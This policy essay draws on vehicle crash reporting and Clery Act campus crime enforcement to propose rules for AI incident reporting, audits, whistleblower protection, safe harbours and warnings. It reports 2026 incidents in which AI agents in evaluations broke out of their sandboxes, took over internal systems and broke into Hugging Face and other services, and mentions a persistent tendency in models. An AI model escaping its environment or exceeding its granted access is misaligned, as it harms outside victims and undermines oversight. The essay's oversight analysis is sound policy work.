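On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver struck a pedestrian and threw the person into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit the pedestrian and stopped, then moved again and dragged the pedestrian about 20 feet. NHTSA's *Consent Order*, which settled the case in September 2024, records that Cruise gave the agency a video of the crash and the dragging on 3 October. But the written report Cruise filed later that day left out the dragging, as did its follow-up on 11 October. Cruise first described the dragging in a report on 3 November.

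Cruise agreed to pay $1.5 million, according to *GM's Cruise hit with fine and consent order for crash* (Chapman, 2024). The company also checked its earlier reports and added missing details to four of them, all about low-speed crashes without severe injuries. It had to report regularly to NHTSA on its mileage, software updates and traffic violations for at least two years.

The order now allows fines of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations. In the example with a $50 million loss from reporting and *m* equal to 1, a fine of $1.5 million would deter under-reporting only if the chance of discovery were at least 97 per cent. With the maximum fine, a 26 per cent chance would be enough. The size of the fine can therefore matter a great deal, but only if companies expect the regulator to impose a fine near the maximum.

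Cruise lost far more than the fine. California revoked its licence to carry passengers in driverless cars, and the company suspended driverless service nationwide and recalled all 950 of its cars, according to Newsday. It is hard to say how much of this was due to the omission rather than the crash itself, so the case doesn't show that a cover-up hurts a company more than an honest report would. But a regulator with independent evidence can catch an incomplete report, as NHTSA could here because it had the video. Someone who relied on the written reports would have learned about the dragging a month late.

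#### Tesla's late reports

In August 2025 NHTSA opened an inquiry into why Tesla had reported many crashes months after they happened (Shepardson, 2025). The rules at the time required Tesla to report most of these crashes within one or five days of receiving notice. According to NHTSA (2025), Tesla had sent many of the late reports in a single batch and others on a rolling basis. Tesla attributed the delays to a problem with its data collection, which it said it had fixed.

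That may well be true, but outsiders can't tell a genuine data fault from a convenient one. Delay can also benefit a company even if it eventually reports everything, because a crash from last spring is unlikely to make the news.

NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025) shows what a regulator has to ask to tell the difference. NHTSA lists more than 100 reports and asks when Tesla first received notice of each crash. It requests a history of system outages since August 2021 and an explanation of how employees found crashes that Tesla attributed to an "internal data process review". NHTSA also asks why Tesla had not reported a crash that killed four people, which the agency had seen in a newspaper.

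An AI regulator would need similar powers to examine a developer's systems for finding incidents.

#### The order in its present form

NHTSA relaxed the order in 2025. It replaced the one-day deadline for the most serious crashes with the five-day deadline, partly because its staff often did not follow up for several days. This change seems reasonable, but two others would be mistakes in an AI register.

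Under the old version, a company with no crashes in a month had to file a report confirming this. NHTSA dropped this requirement to reduce paperwork, but a company can now hide its only crash of the month without filing a false report.

NHTSA also stopped requiring several companies to report the same crash, unless they have materially different information, after finding that duplicate reports added little and sometimes caused confusion. But when a car maker and its software supplier both have to report, neither can easily leave out a crash, because the other's report would reveal the omission. An AI developer and the business that deployed its model could check each other in the same way, and a common identifier for each incident would avoid most of the confusion.

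In 2026 NHTSA proposed to extend the order unchanged for another three years. Most of the 14 public comments supported this, including one from Consumer Reports (2026), but many also asked for changes. NHTSA declined to require near-miss reports, total mileage or independent verification of what companies submit (*Agency Information Collection Activities*, 2026). It said that verification would delay urgent information, and that it already compares reports with police records, news stories and consumer complaints.

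NHTSA regards the order as an early warning of possible defects, and says it did not design the order for "apples-to-apples" comparisons between companies. The agency does not need mileage to spot a possible defect, since it can ask for the figure when it investigates. The public cannot request mileage, so it cannot tell from the database whether Tesla accounts for 85 per cent of reports because its software is worse or because its cars drive more. heise online's *US authority investigates* notes that NHTSA itself attributes Tesla's high total partly to the size of its fleet.

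The order is also temporary, unlike the Clery Act. The current version expires in April 2028 unless NHTSA renews it. In 2025 the agency planned to propose a permanent rule that November, according to Mondaq, but in May 2026 it was still planning to. Until it adopts one, the companies that file the reports can keep lobbying NHTSA to shorten them, and the agency can agree without a vote in Congress.

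## Fines, audits and protection for honest reporters

A fine deters false reporting only if someone is likely to discover the falsehood. Under the Clery Act, that depends mostly on how often and how thoroughly the Department of Education checks a college's figures.

### How the Department checks a college

The Department's Federal Student Aid office enforces the Act. Federal Student Aid's *Background Information* describes the procedure, which has five steps:

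1. The office opens a review after a complaint, worrying news coverage or serious problems in the college's own independent audit. It also selects some colleges without any such prompt.
2. Reviewers may compare the annual security report with the campus crime log and with local police records.
3. The Department sends the college a preliminary report, and the college responds.
4. The Department considers the response and issues a final determination.
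5. It decides whether to fine the college, and how much.

The case of Liberty University, a private university in Virginia, took almost three years. According to the U.S. Department of Education's *Campus Crime Final Program Review Determination* (2024), the Department received a credible complaint in May 2021, told Liberty about the review in February 2022 and sent its preliminary report in May 2023. Liberty replied in June, sent a second response in September and supplied more information on nine other dates. The Department closed the review on 5 March 2024.

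The reviewers chose files from the campus police and from the offices that discipline students and staff, some at random and others on their own judgement. They also checked a sample of incident reports against the daily crime log. *Record-Breaking $14 Million Fine Imposed for Noncompliance with the Clery Act* (Hatzis, 2024) reports that they found 74 violations for under-reported offences and 1,452 crimes missing from the log. Liberty agreed to pay $14 million, spend another $2 million on safety and compliance, and accept two years of monitoring.

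The maximum fine was $71,545 per violation in January 2025 and rises with inflation, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Clery Act, as Amended by the Stop Campus Hazing Act* (2025). The statute requires that the Secretary "shall impose" a penalty on a college that has substantially misrepresented its crimes, as Safe Campuses' *The Clery Act Stands Firm on Statutory Foundations Amid Shifting Enforcement Priorities* notes, but the Department has a lot of freedom over the amount. Liberty University said in 2023 that its preliminary fine was $37.5 million, and the settlement reduced it by more than 60 per cent.

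Hatzis lists the four largest fines before Liberty's:

| College | Year | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| Liberty University | 2024 | $14,000,000 |
| Michigan State University | 2019 | $4,500,000 |
| Pennsylvania State University | 2016 | $2,397,500 |
| University of California, Berkeley | 2020 | $2,350,000 |
| University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill | 2020 | $1,500,000 |

The Michigan State and Penn State fines followed sexual abuse scandals involving a sports doctor and a former football coach. Liberty's fine was about 1.2 per cent of its 2022 operating revenue of $1.2 billion (Fortune, 2024). Liberty students received about $880 million in federal aid in the 2022–23 award year, so losing access to aid would have been far worse than the fine.

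### Reviews are rare

More than 11,000 schools had to submit crime figures, but the Department had conducted only 54 audits since 2001, according to the University of Kansas' *Professor: Universities underreporting sexual assault by as much as 44 percent* (2015). It audited large universities more often, reaching 31 of the 269 with at least 10,000 students over about 12 years, or roughly 1 per cent a year. Pacific Standard's *University Assault Audits Don’t Tell the Full Story* says that an audit begins with a visit of a few days but can continue for a year or more.

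In March 2025 the Department dismissed almost half of its 4,133 employees and closed most of its regional offices, according to Faegre Drinker (2025). Whiteboard Advisors put Federal Student Aid's total loss at more than 700 people, including earlier dismissals and buyouts.

The layoffs seem to have spared the specialist Clery Group but affected some regional offices that conduct reviews, according to *Is the Clery Act On Life Support* from NACCOP, an association of campus compliance officers. The Department was still opening cases late in 2025, when it announced a review of Brown University (U.S. Department of Education, 2025). The Clery Center expects that another agency would take over enforcement if Congress closed the Department.

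There are signs of weaker oversight in a related area, civil rights complaints about how schools handle sexual violence. Cohen and Smith Richards (2026), in *Senators Demand Investigation Into Trump Administration’s Diminished Oversight of Campus Sexual Assaults*, found that the Department had received more than 200 new complaints of this kind since President Trump's second term began. It had investigated 29 and found fault with one school district. These figures don't show how many Clery reviews the Department is conducting.

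A disclosure law can stay in force while officials largely stop checking the disclosures. A law for AI companies should set a minimum number of audits, so that an administration could not abandon them simply by cutting staff.

### What happens to the figures during an audit

Corey Rayburn Yung, a law professor at the University of Kansas, used the audits to test whether universities count honestly when nobody is checking. For *Concealing Campus Sexual Assault* (2015), he took the 31 large universities that the Department had audited between 2001 and 2012. He compared the number of sexual assaults they reported before, during and after the audit. PreventConnect's *Clery reporting and prevention* (2015) gives the main results:

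- Reported sexual assaults rose by about 44 per cent on average during an audit.
- Afterwards they fell to a level statistically indistinguishable from the one before.
- Reports of aggravated assault, robbery and burglary rose by closer to 10 per cent, which was not statistically significant.
- Police figures for sexual assault in the surrounding areas showed no similar rise.
- Sexual assault figures returned to their old level even at universities that the Department had fined.

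If the counts made during audits were complete, universities left out about 31 per cent of assaults in years without an audit. For example, a university that reported 144 assaults under audit would otherwise have reported 100, leaving out 44.

These are only the reported assaults. In the 1993–94 survey of students, victims had told some authority about roughly a fifth of sexual assaults. Together, the two figures suggest that the statistics for an ordinary year included about one assault in seven, though the survey is old and covered different colleges.

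Campus Safety Magazine's *Study Shows Colleges Continue to Underreport Sexual Assault* (2015) notes that universities may over-count during an audit because they fear a reprimand. For example, an administrator might include an assault that happened just outside the area the Act covers. Yung's comparison cannot rule out that such over-counting contributed to the 44 per cent.

Students might also report more assaults when they know that officials are investigating. Yung thought this unlikely because few students would have heard of an audit. He found only 17 news reports about audits from before 2009, according to Pacific Standard. Penn State was an exception because its investigation was national news. Its reported rate rose 14-fold.

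The choice of universities is another weakness. Local complaints about sexual assaults or other violent crimes triggered most of the audits, according to the American Psychological Association's *Many universities undercount sexual assaults on campus, research finds* (2015). An unusually high number of assaults in one year could have led to both the complaints and the higher figures, which would then have fallen even if the universities had reported honestly. Some of the 31 universities showed no rise.

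Under-counting still seems the most likely main explanation, because other investigators have often found reports that colleges left out. A survey of students would be a useful check. Congress passed a law in 2022 requiring the Department to track sexual violence on campuses, but *Why Federal Data on Campus Sexual Assault Is Still Missing* (Blake, 2026) reports that the data do not yet exist. Even if over-counting explains the whole rise, it is bad for a public register when the figures depend on whether anyone is watching.

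### Why the fines did so little

When Yung published his study, the maximum fine was $35,000 per violation. He recommended higher fines, more audits and probation for offenders.

The rarity of audits probably mattered more than the size of the fines. If a large university has a 1 per cent chance of an audit each year, and an audit can catch a false figure for up to seven years (about the period that Liberty's review covered), the chance that an audit will cover that figure is about 7 per cent.

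Suppose also that auditors always find the missing crimes and that applicants react no worse to a cover-up than to honest figures. The fine would still have to be almost 14 times what the university would lose by reporting honestly. A $14 million fine would therefore deter a cover-up only if honest figures cost the university no more than about $1 million, which is one year's fees from 50 students who pay $20,000 each.

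Doubling the chance of an audit would reduce the necessary fine by slightly more than half. It would also catch problems sooner, and a higher fine for false figures achieves nothing if nobody checks the figures.

### Penalties in the AI laws

California can fine a large frontier developer up to $1 million per violation for failing to report an incident, according to METR's comparison of the AI laws. The same maximum applies to false statements and to breaches of the developer's own published safety framework. METR describes the fines in New York and Illinois as similar, and New York allows up to $3 million for repeat violations. Under Article 101 of the EU AI Act, the maximum fine for a developer of general-purpose models is 3 per cent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

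The table applies these maximums to a hypothetical developer with annual revenue of $10 billion. Reporting an incident would cost the developer $50 million, and its customers would react no worse to a cover-up than to an honest report.

| Law | Maximum fine for hiding the incident | Chance of discovery needed for honesty to pay |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | $1 million | 98% |
| New York, RAISE Act | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat | 98%, or 94% for a repeat |
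| Illinois, SB 315 | Similar to California's | About 98% |
| EU AI Act | $300 million | 14% |

The state fines are too small to matter much to a company of this size. A prosecutor might find several violations in one cover-up, such as a missing report and a false statement about it, but three would still cost the company only $3 million. By contrast, the fines for hiding a car crash from federal regulators grow with each day of delay.

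The European fine could be large enough, but regulators seldom impose the maximum. If the Commission imposed $30 million, a tenth of the maximum, the necessary chance of discovery would rise to 63 per cent.

California's penalty also applies only to developers with revenue above $500 million. METR's summary of the law mentions no fine for smaller developers that fail to report an incident. This gap is strange because a start-up may have fewer safeguards than an established company.

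A better rule would tie the maximum fine to revenue, as the EU does, and treat each month of concealment as a separate violation. The fine could be smaller if discovery were more likely. In the example above, raising the chance of discovery from 20 to 60 per cent would reduce the required fine from $200 million to about $33 million.

### Audits that could find a hidden incident

There are far fewer frontier developers than colleges. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) puts the number at roughly five. The Department completed only 54 audits in more than a decade, but the same number would let a regulator audit all five developers every year for almost 11 years.

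The institute was assessing a proposed federal framework under which the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body, would evaluate models before release. It warned that developers could release a model anyway if the center missed its deadline, so the requirement would be effective only to the extent that the center had enough staff and tools. It also suggested that, because there are so few companies, a government assessment could be faster and more independent than one from a new private industry. Both points apply to audits of incident reports.

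An auditor needs to see more than the incidents a company chooses to report. Colleges in the student aid programmes must give the Department of Education timely access to records and reasonable access to staff. An AI law should give auditors the same access to logs, monitoring alerts and engineers.

Random samples worked well enough at Liberty but would be of little use here. Anthropic found four serious break-ins among roughly 481 million transcripts. If each break-in had left a single transcript, an auditor who read a million transcripts at random would have had less than a 1 per cent chance of finding any of them. The auditor would have to search all the logs with its own software and then read the transcripts it flagged. This is feasible because an agent's actions, unlike most of what happens on a campus, can leave a complete electronic record.

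Illinois will require every large frontier developer to hire an independent auditor each year from 2028. The developer must provide the materials the auditor reasonably needs, and the auditor cannot have a financial interest in the developer. But METR explains that the audit covers the part of the law on safety frameworks and transparency reports. Incident reporting is in a different part. An auditor might check whether a company had followed its own procedures for handling incidents, but the law does not clearly require anyone to look for unreported incidents. Illinois could fix this by adding incident reports to the audit.

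California has focused first on who does the auditing. Governor Gavin Newsom recently signed two bills, SB 813 and AB 1405, and ordered state agencies to put them into effect quickly. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee describes a commission that would set auditing standards. It could suspend auditors and designate the best qualified as independent verification organisations, which can assess whether a system goes beyond the legal minimum. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) explained that the bill set minimum standards for audits that other state laws call for.

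A register of auditors does not by itself require developers to hire one. In November 2026 a state report recommended mandatory independent oversight throughout training, development and deployment, along with wider incident reporting, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). If the legislature agrees, California will have approved auditors and developers will have to use them. That would be a considerable improvement on the Clery Act, under which most colleges can expect to go decades without a review.

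Regulators also need a way to investigate individual incidents. GovAI points out that the EU does not require an independent investigation even when a developer reports a serious incident. The investigations into some of the 2026 incidents were voluntary and limited, and they left important questions unanswered. GovAI recommends requiring independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. It also wants more reliable ways to trace an agent to its developer, which would help when a victim knows only that some agent broke in.

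### Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Two companies have begun to admit outsiders without being legally required to. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that six METR employees would have access similar to that of Anthropic's staff. The company compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions.

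OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). It has agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which test or study AI models. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

These arrangements should make it harder to hide an incident. Anthropic found its fourth break-in while assembling transcripts for METR, so even preparing for an outside review can uncover incidents. Assessors who can talk to engineers may also hear about problems that no log search would reveal.

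But bank examiners work for the government and a bank cannot send them away, whereas the AI assessors have access only by agreement. An organisation that depends on a company's goodwill for access may be reluctant to embarrass it, though METR's reputation also depends on its willingness to do so. An assessor who studies only one new model might also never hear about an incident in another team.

The law could keep the arrangement and remove its main weaknesses. Assessors would have to tell the regulator about any reportable incident they came across, without the company's redactions. The company could still redact technical secrets from the published version, but not the fact that an incident had happened. It would also need the regulator's permission to end an assessor's access.

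### Employees who know about an incident

An employee may be the only person able to expose an incident that left no victim. If ten engineers know about a hidden incident and each independently has a 5 per cent chance of reporting it, there is a 40 per cent chance that at least one will. In practice their decisions affect one another, since engineers who see a colleague punished for speaking up will probably keep quiet.

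The final determination against Liberty University included a finding that the university had failed to protect a whistleblower from retaliation. Retaliation can therefore be a Clery violation in itself, separate from a failure to report crimes.

California protects two groups of AI employees, according to METR. Staff responsible for assessing or managing risk may report a specific and substantial danger to the public from catastrophic risk. All California-based employees may report what they reasonably believe to be a violation of the law. In *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, Winshell (2025) criticises late amendments that narrowed who qualifies and weakened other safeguards.

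The narrow definition of an incident weakens this protection further. An OpenAI engineer who revealed a breach like the one at Hugging Face would not have exposed an unlawful failure to report. To be protected, the engineer would have had to rely on some other violation or on the danger to the public. A broader list of reportable events would therefore produce more reports and protect more whistleblowers.

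The Illinois law goes further in one respect, protecting good-faith disclosure of any violation without specifying who must receive it. METR therefore thinks it may cover an employee who goes to the press. In Europe, employees whose contracts fall under EU law have enforceable protection, and the AI Office has an online tool for whistleblowers. The California Legislature also required the state to give the public a way to report critical safety incidents.

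### The case for a safe harbour

Better detection makes hiding an incident riskier for a company. A **safe harbour**, which is a legal promise of reduced or no penalty for those who report promptly and truthfully, also encourages honest reporting.

The economists Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell set out the theory in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994). Suppose a factory that spills chemicals has a 10 per cent chance of being caught and fined $1 million. On average, a spill costs it $100,000 in fines. If the regulator sets the fine for self-reported spills just below $100,000, factories will do better by reporting. A spill still costs them about as much as before, so they have almost the same reason to prevent one. The regulator saves the expense of finding out who was responsible.

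In this argument, the factory that reports a spill still pays a reduced fine, because it would have less reason to prevent spills if it paid nothing. The theory therefore supports a discount for honest reporters but not complete immunity.

The state AI laws do not fine a company just for having an incident, so there is often no fine to reduce in return for honest reporting. The main exception is an incident that reveals a breach of the company's own safety framework. A company deciding whether to report is likely to worry more about lawsuits and lost customers, and the law can protect it only from the lawsuits.

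Suppose that $20 million of the $50 million loss from reporting comes from lawsuits that rely on the company's own report. If the company covered up the incident and was discovered, it would lose $150 million plus a $1 million fine. If the law kept the report out of court, reporting would cost the company $30 million. The chance of discovery needed to make reporting cheaper on average than a cover-up would fall from 33 to 20 per cent.

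The Clery Act gives colleges a narrow legal protection. Courts can't admit evidence of whether a college complied with the Act, except in a case to enforce it. A student who sues over an assault therefore can't use a faulty annual report to prove negligence, but can still use other evidence, such as a broken lock or a missing guard.

Aviation offers honest reporters more protection. Under a voluntary disclosure programme, the US Federal Aviation Administration does not fine an airline that reports its own inadvertent violation before the agency learns of it, stops the violation at once and carries out an agreed fix. A similar policy spares pilots a penalty if they file a confidential report within ten days, but it excludes crimes and accidents. Neither policy prevents passengers from suing an airline after a crash.

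GovAI recommends trying safe harbours for AI developers in a pilot, to encourage early and candid reports. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* suggests protection from liability that arises from taking part in a reporting scheme. It would combine this protection with penalties for negligent or deliberate misreporting, and with independent auditors to help detect it.

### The objection that it excuses negligence

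A safe harbour could let a company escape the consequences of its carelessness. Suppose a developer skips a cheap test of its network controls, and one of its agents breaks into a hospital and shuts down the appointment system. If a prompt report protected the developer from lawsuits, the hospital would have to pay for the damage. Other developers would learn that they could save money on testing and avoid lawsuits by promptly reporting anything that went wrong.

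The Institute for Security and Technology holds that a developer's other duties would get their force from liability for severe harms, "with no blanket safe harbor".

The objection is convincing against a promise that covers everything, but much weaker against one that protects only the act of reporting. Five terms would answer most of it:

1. **The report is protected, but the facts are not.** A court could not admit the report as evidence of fault. The hospital could still sue and obtain the logs, emails and testimony that show what happened.
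2. **The company must report early.** It would have to send a short first report within 72 hours of discovering the incident, and before the regulator had linked the incident to the company.
3. **The report must be complete.** A company that left out an important fact, as Cruise did, would lose the protection and pay the full fine for concealment.
4. **Serious misconduct is excluded.** There would be no protection for deliberate or reckless conduct, or for incidents that killed or seriously injured someone.
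5. **The company must fix the problem.** It would agree a plan with the regulator, and an auditor would check that it had carried the plan out.

Where a state could fine the underlying failure, a company that reported the incident would receive a large discount on the fine instead of a full waiver, as Kaplow and Shavell's argument suggests. The incident would still appear on the public register, so customers could take it into account.

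A company should lose protection for a repeat incident only if it failed to carry out the fix it promised after the first one. Denying protection for every repeat would be too strict, because no developer yet knows how to completely remove a general tendency such as persistence.

In 2026, Anthropic told the Philadelphia police about the false tip nine days after discovering it. It would have missed the 72-hour deadline for the safe harbour, but met California's normal 15-day limit for reporting a critical safety incident. OpenAI might have qualified for the safe harbour after the Hugging Face breach, because it identified its own models as the source.

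A pilot could begin with near misses. They have no victims to compensate, so the objection about negligence is much weaker, and companies can more easily keep them secret. The regulator could offer the protection for two years and use audits to estimate what share of near misses companies reported before and after the protection began. If the share did not rise, there would be little reason to extend the protection to incidents that harmed someone.

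## Warnings issued while the danger lasts

The Clery Act requires colleges to send timely warnings and emergency notifications about continuing dangers, such as a burglar working his way through a residence hall. Similarly, when an AI agent has just entered a company's network, a prompt report to a regulator doesn't help the company unless someone also warns it.

### The two Clery alerts

A robbery could call for a timely warning if the police have not caught the robber. An emergency notification can also concern dangers other than crime, and Campus Safety Magazine's *Timely Warning vs. Emergency Notification* gives the examples of a gas leak, an approaching storm and an outbreak of disease.

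| | Timely warning | Emergency notification |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A reported crime on the Act's list that the college considers a threat | Confirmation of an immediate threat to health or safety |
| Place | Anywhere the crime statistics cover | On the campus only |
| Recipients | The whole campus | The whole campus, or the part of it in danger |
| Speed | "Timely" | Immediately on confirmation |

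The college makes both decisions. The familiar test of a "serious or continuing threat" comes from the Department of Education's handbook, while the regulation refers only to a threat (NACCOP, 2015). *Institutional security policies and crime statistics* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2019) also requires a college to list in its annual report the job titles of the people who confirm an emergency and write the message, and to test its emergency procedures at least once a year.

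A timely warning has to help people prevent similar crimes, so just saying that a robbery took place would hardly be enough. The college must leave out the victim's name and any other details that identify the victim. According to guidance from SMU, a university in Texas, the college may sometimes identify a student who poses a danger, because federal privacy law makes an exception for an "articulable and significant threat".

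A college can hold back an emergency notification only if sending it would hinder efforts to help a victim or contain the danger. Once it has sent one, it does not need to send a timely warning about the same events, but it must follow up with more information as needed.

Neither alert has a fixed deadline. Early drafts of the 2008 amendments mentioned 30 minutes for emergency notifications, according to American School & University's *Timely Notification*, but Congress chose vaguer wording. The Department judges whether a warning was timely by the nature of the crime and the continuing danger. This flexibility is sensible, since 30 minutes could be far too long when a gunman is on campus and needlessly short after a series of car thefts, but it means a college learns only afterwards whether it acted fast enough.

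### Two hours at Virginia Tech

On 16 April 2007 a student at Virginia Tech shot two people in a residence hall. The police did not know who the gunman was or where he had gone. The university emailed the campus at 9:26 a.m., more than two hours after it learned of the shooting. Minutes later the gunman attacked again. He killed 32 people that day and wounded 17.

The emergency notification did not yet exist in the Act, so the case turned on the duty to send a timely warning. It took seven years:

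| Date | Decision | Total fine |
|---|---|---|
| December 2010 | The Department finds that Virginia Tech violated the Act | None yet |
| 2011 | Federal Student Aid fines the university for two violations | $55,000 |
| March 2012 | An administrative law judge overturns both findings | $0 |
| August 2012 | The Secretary of Education restores both findings and the fine for the late warning | $27,500, with the other fine undecided |
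| April 2014 | Virginia Tech confirms that it has paid | $32,500 |

In its 2010 report, the Department argued that a warning "might have made a difference", because people on their guard could have recognised the danger sooner (Campus Safety Magazine's *Dept. of Ed* (2010)). The judge, Ernest Canellos, accepted the email as timely and called the delay "not an unreasonable amount of time", in a passage that Virginia Tech (2012) quoted with approval.

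Secretary Arne Duncan disagreed. Wetmore and Warner, in *Secretary of Education Decides Virginia Tech Violated Clery Act during 2007 Shootings*, write that he rejected both of the university's arguments: that it had no duty to warn, and that its warning was timely anyway. He found it alarming that a university would deny such a duty when two students were dead and the gunman was unidentified. He wrote that Virginia Tech "should have resolved any doubts" by sending the warning earlier, according to Higher Ed Dive.

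Duncan ruled, in effect, that a college must issue a warning once it knows of a grave crime and cannot rule out that the attacker is still nearby, without waiting until it is certain. He did not set a deadline in hours.

Virginia Tech's other violation was having three inconsistent policies on reporting crimes and issuing warnings, one of which it had not shown to the campus. It paid $5,000 for this, according to AACRAO's *Virginia Tech Paid $32,500 in Clery Act Penalties Over Response to Shootings* (2014). An AI developer should publish a single policy on when it will warn people, so that outsiders can hold it to that policy.

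The Associated Press (2014) reported that the university decided not to appeal again, though it still thought the Department had departed from its own earlier guidance. The judge and the Secretary had reached opposite conclusions about the same two hours. An AI law could avoid some of this uncertainty by setting a maximum number of hours for issuing a warning, while still requiring a faster one where the danger is obvious.

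### When warnings cause harm

Warnings can also hurt the people they are about. For *Exploring the Impact of Clery Sexual Assault Timely Warnings* (2024), Linder, Melton and colleagues interviewed 27 people at the University of Utah: five officials who decide when to send warnings, ten staff who support students, and twelve students.

Students often did not know what to do with a warning about a sexual assault. One wanted to know whether the attacker was a stranger or someone the victim knew, because the sensible precautions would differ. A staff member described having to explain why a warning in January was about an assault in September. Another student's friend, a survivor, had stopped reading the safety emails and relied on friends to pass on any that were not about sexual assault.

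Officials also worried about victims. One said that a victim may suffer when she learns that the whole campus, and probably the press, will hear about her assault. The same official said that the attacker also receives the warning and gains time to prepare an alibi. Staff had seen more survivors seek support after a warning, but no rise in formal reports. Some officials suspected that victims were staying silent to avoid setting off another alert.

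This is weak evidence that warnings deter reporting. The students did not directly describe such an effect, and formal reports might have stayed level without any warnings. Reactions may also have been unusually strong at this university, which had been through several murders of women by current or former partners. Linder and colleagues conclude that Congress should probably repeal the Clery Act, but interviews on one campus are not enough evidence to justify repeal.

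Douglas (2019), in *Effectiveness of Clery Act Timely Warnings and Emergency Notifications*, found similar worries in a national survey of 514 campus security authorities, about 10 per cent of those he contacted. Respondents thought the alerts informed people, changed behaviour and produced tips that solved crimes, but they also reported that alerts exposed victims' identities, provoked retaliation and discouraged reporting. These are also officials' impressions, but they come from many campuses.

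Douglas also recalls a warning that described a rape suspect only as a Black man, which made many Black students uneasy. The report turned out to be false.

Campus safety staff also often justify sending fewer warnings by saying that people stop paying attention to frequent alerts. The evidence for this is mixed. In a survey that Linder and colleagues cite, 92 per cent of students said they read the alerts they received, though they may not have acted on them. Some colleges could reduce the risk by offering a separate opt-in mailing list for less urgent incidents.

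AI incidents raise fewer of these problems, because the victim is often a company. But a company may also hesitate to tell anyone about a break-in if a public alert will name it. An AI warning should therefore, like a college's, leave out victims' names unless the victims agree.

### Deadlines in the AI laws

The AI laws set deadlines. METR summarises the ones for frontier developers, and Article 73 of the EU AI Act sets the ones for high-risk systems.

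| Law or code | Incident | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California | Critical safety incident | 15 days |
| New York and Illinois, from 2027 | Critical safety incident | 72 hours |
| All three states | Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems, from December 2027 at the earliest | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement | 2 days |
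| | Death | 10 days |
| | Other serious incidents | 15 days |
| EU code of practice, general-purpose models | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| | Death | 10 days |
| | Serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

These are maximum periods, and California's starts when the developer discovers the incident. Under the European code, a developer must also send updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

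These reports all go to an authority, and none of the reporting duties requires a developer to warn the people at risk. In the state laws, the 24-hour notices come closest to a public warning. In New York and Illinois they go to an appropriate authority, such as the police, which could then warn the public. California's attorney general and Office of Emergency Services can also pass reports to other parts of government, according to the text of the law on Counsel Stack.

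The EU AI Act contains a partial duty to warn, separate from its reporting rules. A provider that finds its high-risk system does not comply with the Act must correct or withdraw it and inform distributors and, where applicable, deployers. A hospital using a faulty diagnostic system should therefore be told, but its patients might not be. Data protection laws often require notice to people whose personal data a hacker has taken, but they may not require any notice when an AI agent steals only source code.

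The deadlines also do not apply to incidents outside the definition, and California officials said the Hugging Face breach fell outside it. OpenAI has since asked the state to strengthen the law (The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*).

### Three intervals in the Hugging Face breach

The time between an incident and a warning has three parts: from the incident to its discovery, from discovery to an official report, and from that report to the warning to those affected. The AI laws limit only the second part.

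OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity in its own network on 19 July and connected it to Hugging Face the next day, when the two companies compared stolen credentials. Discovery therefore came nine days after the break-in began.

If every reporting period had started with that discovery, a report would have been due by 23 July under a 72-hour limit, by 25 July under the European limit for cybersecurity breaches and by 4 August under California's 15-day limit. Moving from 15 days to 72 hours would bring the deadline forward by up to 12 days, but it would not shorten the nine days that passed before OpenAI knew.

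OpenAI told Hugging Face on 20 July, the day it made the connection, without waiting for an official report. It told the public on 21 July. Other victims waited longer. In an update on 28 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the agents had also used four accounts on four other services, and that it was still notifying service owners. One of the accounts belonged to a customer of Modal, a cloud computing platform, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Accessed Cloud Platform Before Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

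Hugging Face, the victim, issued the fastest public warning. It announced the intrusion in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, three days after the attack ended. It advised users to replace their access tokens, which work like passwords, and to check their accounts for unusual activity. It had also told the police and promised to contact anyone affected. The disclosure had much of what a good timely warning needs, though Hugging Face did not yet know whose agents had attacked it.

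The date of discovery can be hard to fix. On 27 June a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual network activity, and responders traced it to agents in a cybersecurity evaluation. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 5 July OpenAI found that agents had taken control of an internal system, and it shut that system down. It resumed the evaluations on 7 July, and agents reached the internet the next day. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response had not understood how significant the agents' communication was.

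A law should count the deadline for a warning from when any responder has good evidence of an incident, not from when senior managers grasp its importance. The Clery Act similarly treats a report to a dean or a coach as a report to the college.

### Who is on the campus of an AI system

A college has its students' email addresses. The people an AI system might harm are more scattered, and they need different information:

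- **Organisations that an agent has attacked** need direct notice of which accounts it used, when, and from which network addresses.
- **Deployers** need to know which version of the model is at fault and what to switch off.
- **Users** need a warning when there is something they can do, such as replacing a password or ignoring certain medical advice.
- **Other developers** need a description of the failure, so that they can search their own logs.

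Warnings to other developers may be especially valuable, since OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to find three break-ins by its own models. A law that required only private notice to Hugging Face might have left those break-ins undiscovered for longer.

Sending every warning to everyone would soon produce the fatigue that colleges fear. The emergency notification is a better precedent than the timely warning, because a college can send it only to the part of the campus in danger. Developers of open-weight models, however, would have to publish their warnings, because they do not know who is running copies.

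### When a warning would help attackers

OpenAI's agents exploited unknown flaws in Artifactory, a program that many companies could be using to store software packages, to reach the internet. If OpenAI had published the details at once, criminals could have used them against those companies before JFrog, Artifactory's maker, fixed the flaws.

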